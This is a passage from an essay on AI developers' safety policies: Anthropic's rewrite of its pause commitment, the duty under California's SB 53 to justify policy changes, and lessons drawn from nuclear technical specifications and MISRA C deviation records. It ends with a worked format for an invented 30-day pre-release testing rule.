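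Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic if it failed to put adequate safeguards in place in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They preferred the last option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

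Williams and Freund also held Anthropic to its own reasoning. If no company can act alone, they argued, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and its efforts seemed to them to fall short of what its argument called for. The argument also didn't rule out modest promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety goals or board approval before the release of models above a certain capability. A company that gives a reason for one change also gives its critics grounds to ask for others. If Anthropic had announced only that it was "updating" its commitments, Williams and Freund could still have called for regulation, but they could not have shown that Anthropic's own position required it.

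thezvi accepted that the company was right to admit that it would not keep its promises, and thanked it for doing so in advance. He still thought that it had broken them, and that this would make it harder for others to trust Anthropic or for developers and governments to coordinate. He quoted Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee who had earlier rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Oliver Habryka, another critic, said that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them. Habryka thought the old policy unworkable and its abandonment correct, but he wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its promises.

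After the rewrite, Hubinger maintained that he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that the lines would never move. Those are different claims, but most people listening to a company explain why they could trust it would not have thought to distinguish them.

These critics and defenders were partly answering different questions. Karnofsky was mainly asking whether the new policy was better, while thezvi was also asking who had relied on the old one. A good reason can justify changing a rule without making up for what people did because they relied on it. Someone may have accepted a job at Anthropic, or decided not to campaign against the company, because they expected it to stop at a certain point. They can't recover those years, even if they learn in 2026 that stopping would have been unwise.

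Anthropic's employees might have described the policy differently if the main rule had read, "We will pause, unless competitors are about to pass the same threshold without similar safeguards." They could still have defended it as a meaningful commitment, but they could hardly have told Habryka that it bound the company no matter what anyone else did.

### A duty to explain in place of a duty to stop

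The rewrite in effect replaced Anthropic's promise to pause with a requirement to publish Risk Reports. These reports must describe any gap between Anthropic's own measures and those it recommends for the industry, and explain why Anthropic thinks it should continue.

Williams and Freund doubt that the second duty would have the same effect. A company that paused would credibly signal that the danger was serious, and might prompt governments and other developers to act. They think a report that called the risk unacceptably high and then justified releasing the model anyway would not get the same reaction. Karnofsky, by contrast, argues that people assess risk more honestly when the answer doesn't oblige them to halt the business.

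Which duty works better depends on how much the threat of a pause distorts the assessment. Suppose a pause would prevent 90 percent of the expected harm from a dangerous model, while a published explanation would prevent 10 percent by alerting others. If the company admitted the danger 20 percent of the time under a duty to stop and 90 percent of the time under a duty to explain, the duty to stop would prevent 18 percent of the harm (0.2 × 90) and the duty to explain 9 percent (0.9 × 10). If the threat of a pause cut admissions to 5 percent, the duty to stop would prevent 4.5 percent, less than the duty to explain. Nobody knows the real figures, but outside reviewers with access to the evidence could reduce the distortion under either duty.

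Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research fits Karnofsky's argument, because by then the announcement did not by itself oblige the company to pause. The company might have announced the same thing under the old policy, though, since METR had already judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold, which would have made a confident denial awkward. The case is also consistent with Williams and Freund's worry, since the company admitted that it had reached a serious threshold without automatically having to delay anything.

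In version 3.0, Anthropic said it would strive not to make the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them", and that it would keep old Roadmaps available so that readers can compare them. This resembles Raz's exclusionary reasons because it limits the reasons Anthropic will accept for future changes. Failure to meet a goal is a real consideration when a company sets its next one, but Anthropic has said in advance that failure alone should not justify a less ambitious goal.

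The February rewrite would have been harder to defend under the same limit, because part of Anthropic's stated reason for dropping some requirements was that it might not be able to meet them. The company could answer that it also had a reason that did not depend on its own ability, which was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. The word "simply" allows that answer, but it also allows the same defense from any company that can find a second reason, and finding one is rarely difficult.

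The changes that followed in April were easier to justify. Anthropic had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, so it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for running them. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Readers need little persuasion to accept a change that follows success or adds oversight. The limit on reasons will matter when Anthropic misses a goal and wants to replace it with an easier one.

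### When the law requires a reason

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its safety policy to publish the new version and a justification for the modification within 30 days. The law doesn't set a standard for the justification. A sentence such as "We made this change to reflect current industry practice" might be enough, although it would fit almost any change and readers couldn't tell from it whether the facts or the developer's priorities had changed.

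The timing also limits what the duty can do. A developer can change its policy on the first of the month, release a model under the new rule on the tenth and publish its reasons on the thirtieth. If it had to publish a proposed change and its reasons in advance, staff and outsiders could object while they might still influence the decision. Advance notice would also delay revisions that improve safety. A legislature could avoid most of this delay by requiring notice only for changes that weaken a commitment, although developers would then have an incentive to describe every change as an improvement.

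It may also be unclear which document the duty covers. Anthropic says that it addresses the new legal requirements in California, New York and the European Union through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It also says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it will address requirements beyond that policy's scope elsewhere. Separate documents are sensible because the law may define catastrophic risk differently from the company. But if the legal duty applied only to the compliance document, a developer could weaken its better-known voluntary policy without having to justify the change, even though journalists and employees may judge the company by that policy.

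SB 53 separately requires developers to follow the policies they publish, which was the issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer that expects to miss a requirement can break it and risk a penalty, or change it first and publish an explanation. Changing it first is more open, and sometimes it is right. But if almost any explanation is enough, the duty to follow the policy will encourage developers to weaken requirements they are about to break.

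A better test of adequacy is what readers can learn from the reason. "Competitors are moving ahead without similar safeguards" is a start, but every developer could say this at the same time, and all of them could use it to justify weakening their policies. A developer could instead name the safeguard that competitors lack, explain why matching them is safer than holding out, and state what competitors would have to do for the old rule to return. Anthropic did part of this in 2026 when it described the circumstances in which it would match its competitors' safeguards. Regulators could ask for that much without deciding whether the change was wise.

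### Whether having to explain a change prevents it

Karnofsky has given one piece of evidence that people decide differently when they expect to have to explain their decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on how its safeguards met the requirements of its third safety level. When staff later considered exempting a customer from the filters or changing how the filters worked, somebody often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the report's next update. Karnofsky thought this discouraged changes that would increase risk, without ruling any out.

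This is one insider's impression, and he was defending a policy that relies on the same mechanism. It is still believable, because the pressure came before the decision and from colleagues who would have to write the explanation. An engineer who can't think of a respectable way to describe an exemption has reason to doubt it. The changes he described were also small and frequent, and a team that wants to loosen one filter may decide that the gain isn't worth writing an awkward explanation.

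The February rewrite was a much larger change, and Anthropic made it despite having to explain it. Karnofsky had argued for it for about a year, and during that time the prospect of public criticism may have affected what the company put in place of the old promise. Williams and Freund thought that the Risk Reports and the Roadmap added significant value and helped to make up for the loss. If the company could have dropped the promise silently, it would have had less reason to offer anything in return. Having to explain a change may therefore improve it even when it doesn't prevent it, but we can't tell from one rewrite how Anthropic would have behaved without an audience.

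Counting published revisions won't show whether a duty to give reasons stops companies from weakening their rules, either. Suppose staff at one company propose ten weaker rules in a year, and managers abandon seven because they would have to justify them. Outsiders see three weaker rules with three explanations, and may conclude that the duty only produces paperwork. At another company, staff propose three weaker rules and managers approve them all. The published records look the same, although the duty prevented seven changes at the first company and none at the second.

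To test whether having to justify changes publicly deters a developer from weakening its safety rules, researchers would need to see the proposals that never became policy. The developer could log every suggested change to a safety rule, with the reason offered, the decision and the grounds for it. An outside evaluator working inside the company could then compare rules whose changes need a public justification with rules that managers can alter privately. If staff abandoned proposals to weaken a rule more often in the first group, and wrote in the log that they could not defend them, that would be good evidence of deterrence. The evaluator would also have to check whether managers were moving the rules they most wanted to change into the private group.

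## Arguments against stating reasons, and formats that answer them

A developer could avoid awkward explanations by publishing only its rules. Several decent arguments support doing this, though it can look evasive. Some of these arguments also show how to write a reason that causes less trouble.

### Reasons that reach further than the rule

A reason is nearly always more general than the rule it supports. Suppose the invented company tests each model for 30 days "because we cannot undo the harm if somebody else finds a weakness first". The same reason applies to a model it lends to a business partner and to a new feature that lets customers retrain the model, so a critic can fairly ask why the company doesn't test those for 30 days too. By explaining its rule, the company seems to have accepted a principle that covers many more cases than the rule does, including some its drafters never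 considered.

When Anthropic argued in 2026 that no company could contain the risk alone, Williams and Freund replied that it should therefore push harder for regulation. A cautious lawyer might have advised the company to say less about its reasons.

Part of this burden is a benefit. If the company can't explain why a partner's copy needs less testing than the public's, it has probably found a gap in its rules. If it can, perhaps because the partner uses a closed system and the company can withdraw the model within an hour, it only has to add a sentence.

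The objection also applies more to sweeping reasons than to modest ones. If a company gives the reason "We will never expose anyone to a risk we could have found," much of what it does will contradict that reason. If it says "With our last three models, outside teams found serious weaknesses in the fourth week," it commits itself to little beyond testing similar models for at least that long. Still, nobody can foresee every case, so the company needs a way to narrow a reason without reconsidering the rule.

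### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why

People often support the same law for different reasons. One person may want to protect endangered species out of a duty to nature, another because those species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. The legal scholar Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. He argues that judges with clashing moral views can decide many cases quickly and still work together because they agree on who wins and on a narrow explanation, without trying to settle the deeper theory. Rules make such agreement easier. People can agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense, and that it applies to a driver named Jones, without sharing a theory of criminal punishment.

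Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer on why the US Sentencing Commission relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scale of punishments. Breyer said the commissioners couldn't work one out because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions. He suggested that doubters rank all crimes by how much punishment each deserves, then compare their list with their friends' lists.

AI developers negotiating a joint pledge have a similar problem. One company may want 30 days of testing because it fears a pandemic, another because it fears lawsuits, and a third because it wants the whole industry to slow down. If they had to agree on a full justification first, they might never sign. The sixteen companies at Seoul promised to publish safety policies without first agreeing on what the thresholds should be. Sunstein describes legislators doing much the same when they require regulation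 to be "feasible" and leave others to decide what that means.

But his argument doesn't favour silence, because the judges he describes nearly always give reasons and leave out only the theory of justice behind them. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observes that people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more specific. The three companies could all accept the evidence about the fourth week, whatever they think about pandemics, and their staff would also find that kind of reason the most useful.

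The companies' deeper disagreement returns when someone proposes revising the rule. Suppose testing improves and outside teams stop finding anything serious after day ten. The company that fears a pandemic might accept a shorter period, but the one that valued the delay would not. The shared reason can't settle this because it doesn't cover delay. A joint pledge could prepare for this by letting each company add its own reasons to the shared one. Sixteen separate statements would be untidy, but they would show in advance which companies might leave the agreement and why.

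### Promises that nobody reopens

A promise can reassure people because they believe it is final. If a company publishes the assumption behind its promise, it tells everyone how it might get out of that promise.

This matters when a rival is deciding whether to match the 30-day rule. Suppose the rival gains 4 units if both companies wait, loses 6 if it waits while the other launches early, and gains nothing if it doesn't wait. It should wait only if it thinks the other company is more than 60 percent likely to keep its word, since at 60 percent the expected gain and loss are equal (0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6). A rival that puts the chance at 65 percent will wait. If it then reads that the rule depends on an assumption that the company itself will judge, it may lower its estimate to 55 percent and launch early. The company then has less reason to wait too, so a small loss of trust can undo the arrangement.

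Stating the reason could also raise the estimate. A rival that sees only a promise may wonder why the company would keep it, whereas the evidence about the fourth week shows that the company would endanger its own product by stopping early. Leaving out the reason doesn't make a promise final either. Many people thought Anthropic's promise to pause was firm, but Anthropic dropped it.

How hard a promise is to reopen depends mostly on who can change it, how quickly, and what they lose by changing it. A company can explain its rule and still refuse to discuss it in the week of a launch, which is roughly what Raz recommended.

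The company can also choose assumptions its rivals can check. Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what competitors do, and the company admits it will often lack the information to tell whether those conditions apply. Outsiders will usually know even less. A condition such as "testers found no serious weakness after day ten in four models in a row" is much easier to verify, provided someone independent can see the results.

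### What courts and regulators could do with a reason

A company that publishes reasons with its rules can be accused of making false statements as well as of breaking the rules. If it writes that testers never find serious weaknesses after the fourth week, a lawyer who later obtains a report of one from the fifth week can show that the statement was false. The lawyer might also argue that the reason contains a promise of its own, for example to test anything that could do irreversible harm.

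Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law's requirement to publish a safety policy applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum penalty would cost even the smallest of them less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to deter such a company from stating its reasons, though bad publicity or private lawsuits might.

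However, even if a company withholds its reason for a rule, its managers will have discussed the rule in emails that a court may be able to obtain. A short, accurate reason written beforehand could look better than those emails. It could also help the company defend its reading of an ambiguous rule, as OpenAI had to do over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The company can reduce the risk by dating its factual claims. For example, it could write "In our last three tests before March 2026, testers found no serious weaknesses after the fourth week" instead of "Testers never find serious weaknesses after the fourth week." The dated claim stays true even if testers later find such a weakness, and staff can see how old the evidence is.

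### Details too dangerous or valuable to publish

If a company explains that the weaknesses it found in the fourth week of testing all involved switching languages mid-conversation, it tells attackers where to start. Competitors might also learn something about how it builds or tests its models.

Publishing a rule sometimes gives away more than publishing the reason for it would. Anthropic said that its standard security measures did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, which was enough to show a would-be thief on the staff where the gap was. Its explanation that few employees could steal a model added little.

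Developers can already withhold details. SB 53 lets them redact their published policies to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Anthropic may redact its Risk Reports to meet legal obligations, protect intellectual property, keep the public safe or preserve people's privacy, or for other reasons. It promises to note each redaction in the public version and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be very general. Outside reviewers who examine a report also judge whether its redactions reasonably balance the company's interests against society's.

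The company could handle the reason for a rule in the same way. The public version would state that testers found serious weaknesses in the fourth week, the staff version would describe them, and an outside reviewer would confirm that the two versions agreed. The public would lose little, because the case for 30 days depends on when testers found the weaknesses, not on how to exploit them. A threshold for biological weapons is harder to explain publicly, since the best argument for it might resemble instructions. The company might then be able to publish little more than the reviewer's opinion.

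Outsiders should be most suspicious of redactions that protect intellectual property. A company can describe almost any embarrassing test result as confidential business information.

### Reasons that are not the real ones

Suppose five executives approve the 30-day rule. Two want to protect the public, two want to please regulators, and one agrees because the testing firm won't sign a shorter contract. The evidence about the fourth week may be true and still not have been anyone's motive. A vague sentence such as "We are committed to rigorous testing" is tempting because each executive can read her own motive into it.

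But a reason can justify a rule without being the motive for it. If a town lowers a speed limit to please one influential resident, and the change prevents accidents, drivers still have a good reason to obey it. Staff at the company need to know whether the evidence supports 30 days more than they need to know what each executive was thinking.

Outsiders can also judge the company by whether it acts on its stated reason. If testers find a serious weakness in the sixth week and the company doesn't change the rule, it is probably deciding for some other reason.

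That doesn't excuse inventing a reason. If the history is mixed, the company can say so: "We chose 30 days because it was the shortest contract available, and three tests since then suggest it is about right."

### Nuclear operating limits and their bases

Operators of American nuclear plants publish reasons under rules that limit the effect those reasons can have. A plant's binding limits, called technical specifications, are part of its operating licence. Some protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one of these, the operator must shut it down and can't restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees. Others, called limiting conditions for operation, set the lowest level at which safety equipment must perform.

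Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, a company applying for a licence to operate a nuclear facility must summarise its reasons for the limits it proposes, except administrative ones. The summary "shall not become part of the technical specifications", so the company can explain a limit without making the explanation binding.

For licences from before 1969, the same regulation treats the plant's entire safety analysis as binding if the licence designates no technical specifications. If an AI developer doesn't mark which parts of its policy are rules and which are explanations, someone could similarly argue that the whole policy is binding.

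In a 1993 policy statement, the NRC listed questions that a plant operator's stated reasons, which it calls bases, should answer. For a limiting condition, the operator should explain why this is the lowest performance at which the plant can run safely. If the operator may keep running the plant for a time after equipment falls below that level, it should justify this too. For a routine test, the operator should explain what the test verifies and why it is done that often. The NRC also asked for the basis of each number. An AI developer that followed this practice would have to explain why its threshold is a doubling of progress, or why 200 employees must see an unredacted report.

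When a plant doesn't meet one of these limiting conditions, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow a remedial action that the specifications permit. Staff on a night shift can therefore look up what to do when a pump fails, instead of working it out from the purpose of the limit.

An operator needs the NRC's approval before changing a limit, but it has more freedom to change the stated reasons, called bases. For example, the licence for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lets the operator change the bases without prior approval, unless the change would also require a new limit or needs approval under the NRC's general rules on plant changes. The operator must review each change internally, keep the bases consistent with the plant's safety analysis, and report its changes to the NRC periodically. It can therefore correct an outdated reason without applying to amend its licence.

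Non-binding reasons can still acquire legal force if another rule refers to them. Operators could generally change a plant or its procedures without approval, unless the change affected the technical specifications or raised a safety question that the NRC had not reviewed (NRC, 1999). Among other tests, a change needed approval if it reduced the margin of safety "as defined in the basis for any technical specification". The wording of a basis could therefore help determine what an operator was free to do, although the basis was not part of the limits. The NRC replaced that test later the same year (Federal Register, 1999). A developer that wants its reasons only to guide interpretation should check that its other rules don't use them for anything else.

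Another risk is that a company will move the strict parts of a rule into a document it can change by itself. From 1969, the NRC put nearly all its requirements for reactors into the technical specifications. Operators had to apply for so many amendments that, according to the Federal Register (1995), the work distracted them and the NRC's staff from the more important requirements. The NRC therefore let operators move the less important ones to documents they controlled. A member of the public objected that companies could then change those requirements without giving anyone a chance to intervene. The NRC replied in 1994 that its existing procedures would identify the changes that still needed its approval. An AI developer has no such regulator, so if it shortens a rule and lengthens the explanation, readers should check what it has moved from one to the other.

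It is unclear how much the bases have improved safety. The NRC expected better bases, clearer specifications and fewer unnecessary disturbances to reactors to help make plants safer. Because it made these changes together, a later fall in accidents would not show how much the bases had contributed. The work was also substantial. The NRC estimated that a response to its 1993 policy would take about 4,000 hours on average, or roughly two years of one person's time, although that covered much more than writing reasons.

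### Coding rules with a procedure for exceptions

Nuclear operators have little say over exceptions, but people who write software for cars and other critical systems can often approve their own exceptions. Many of them use the programming language C, which makes some dangerous mistakes easy. MISRA, a collaboration between manufacturers, component suppliers and engineering consultancies, publishes guidelines that restrict their use of C.

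*A Rationale-Based Classification* (2021) sorts the MISRA C guidelines by the reason each one exists. It argues that this will make programmers who don't read the full text less likely to misunderstand the guidelines, and will help teams decide more wisely whether to follow a guideline or deviate from it. Both benefits are plausible, and a company could test them by giving the classification to some teams and not others.

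MISRA (2020) accepts that following a guideline is sometimes unreasonable or even impossible. For example, rewriting old code that has a good record may introduce a new defect, so a team has to weigh that risk against the benefit of compliance. A team that deviates can still claim compliance, but only if it follows a disciplined process. Without one, MISRA warns, people can easily abuse the freedom to deviate, which will at best make the claim less credible and at worst make the software less safe.

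MathWorks makes tools that generate code, and its *Deviations Rationale for MISRA C:2012 Compliance* shows what a record of a deviation from a coding guideline includes. The record identifies the guideline and the circumstances in which the team may depart from it, justifies the departure with a risk assessment, shows how the software remains safe, and describes what could go wrong. For example, one guideline requires a program to check any error information that a function returns. An engineer who wants to skip the check has to consider what would happen if an error went unnoticed, so she can't just write "not needed".

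Some exceptions are so common that deciding each one separately would waste time. In 2021, MISRA published a set of permits for common cases. Under the Bao software project's *MISRA Compliance*, a programmer who wants to deviate from a rule first checks whether a permit covers her case, then records the deviation. The invented company could use a permit for smaller, weaker versions of a model that has already passed its 30 days. That would spare staff a pointless test without leaving them to decide which models are harmless.

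The grounds for an exception matter as much as its documentation. An older MISRA text, which MISRA (2013) has replaced but keeps for reference, allowed deviations when a team could not otherwise meet its safety or quality requirements, so a launch date alone would not have justified one.

MISRA expects the organisation that commissions the software and the one that writes it, which may be two departments of one company, to negotiate what counts as acceptable compliance and to take part in checking it. An AI developer usually has no customer who could refuse an exception to its safety policy, so it would have to give that power to someone who isn't in charge of launching the model.

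*A Rationale-Based Classification* calls MISRA C the most widespread subset of C. Its wide use suggests that engineers can work with a system of rules, reasons and recorded exceptions. It doesn't show that the reasons prevent mistakes, since many customers require compliance.

| | Nuclear limits | MISRA C | Anthropic's safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes a rule | The operator applies and the NRC approves | MISRA | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose, and the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
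| Who changes a reason | Often the operator alone | MISRA | The same people, for reasons in the policy itself |
| Who handles hard cases | The limits list permitted remedies; the NRC decides on further changes | The project team, under criteria agreed with its customer | The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets and applies the policy |

Anthropic separates these powers less than the nuclear industry does. Its Responsible Scaling Officer implements and interprets the policy and helps propose changes to it. As checks, Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches anonymously, including to someone other than that officer, and commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers look at procedure, not outcomes, so they could confirm that the right person interpreted a rule but not check whether the interpretation was sensible.

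### The 30-day rule in a new format

The invented company could borrow from both systems. It could mark its reason as non-binding, as nuclear operators do, and require a record for every exception, as MISRA does. The result might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Rule (binding) | We do not release a model to anyone outside the team that built it, including our own employees, until an outside team has tested its safeguards for 30 days. If we replace the safeguards during the test, the 30 days start again. |
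| Reason (not binding) | In our last three tests before March 2026, outside teams found serious weaknesses in the fourth week and none after it. We fix the period in advance because we expect to judge badly in the week of a launch. |
| Assumption | The next model will be no harder to test than the last three. The outside team decides which weaknesses are serious and reports the day it found each one. |
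| Unclear cases | The head of safety decides in writing. She may use the reason to choose between two readings of the rule, but not to shorten the 30 days. Until she decides, staff follow the stricter reading. |
| Exceptions | Only the board's safety committee may grant one, before the release. It must record the risk and what will replace the missing days. We publish a summary within a month. |
| Changes | If testers find a serious weakness after day 28, we review the rule before we release that model. If they find none after day ten in four models in a row, the board may shorten the period. A competitor's launch is not a sufficient reason. A shorter period applies only to models whose testing has not begun. |
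| Confidential detail | Staff can read the full test results. An outside reviewer confirms that they support the reason above. |

On day 19, the manager whose competitor launches on Friday may still believe that this year's larger team has done enough. She can take that argument to the safety committee or use it to propose a shorter period for the next model. But she can't get around the rule by persuading a few tired colleagues on Thursday night that 19 days satisfies its purpose. The company has also written its answers on internal release and the trick of replacing the safeguards on day 28 into the rule itself, so nobody has to infer them.

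This version deals well with the fear that a stated reason will be read as a commitment beyond its rule, because the company has said that the reason helps to interpret this rule and does not bind it elsewhere. Critics can still argue that business partners' models deserve the same test, and they may be right, but they can't claim that the company has already promised to apply it. Several developers could also sign the same binding text and each write their own reasons for it. The company can keep the details of each weakness private.

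The worry that promises could be reopened partly remains. A rival can see that no ordinary revision will shorten a test that has already begun, which is more reassuring than a promise alone. But the board could still repeal the whole rule, including the limits on changing it. It would face a penalty for doing so only if something outside the rule, such as a law or a contract, imposed one.

The legal risk also remains. The nuclear regulation can keep reasons out of the binding limits because it is law, but a company that labels a paragraph "not binding" can't be sure a court will agree. An outside reviewer can confirm the test results, but not that they were why the board approved the rule. A committee that grants every request would make the procedure worthless, so the company has to publish its exceptions. If readers see five exceptions in a year, all just before a competitor's launch, they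 will know that the rule does little to constrain the company.

The format also takes work to write and maintain. If each of the policy's 21 rules needed two days of staff time, the first version would take one person about two months. The company could start with the rules staff most often ask to bend, and use a shorter form where little is likely to change. For a rule it never wants to reopen, such as a ban on helping anyone start a pandemic, it could still give the reason and write "nothing" under the changes it would accept.
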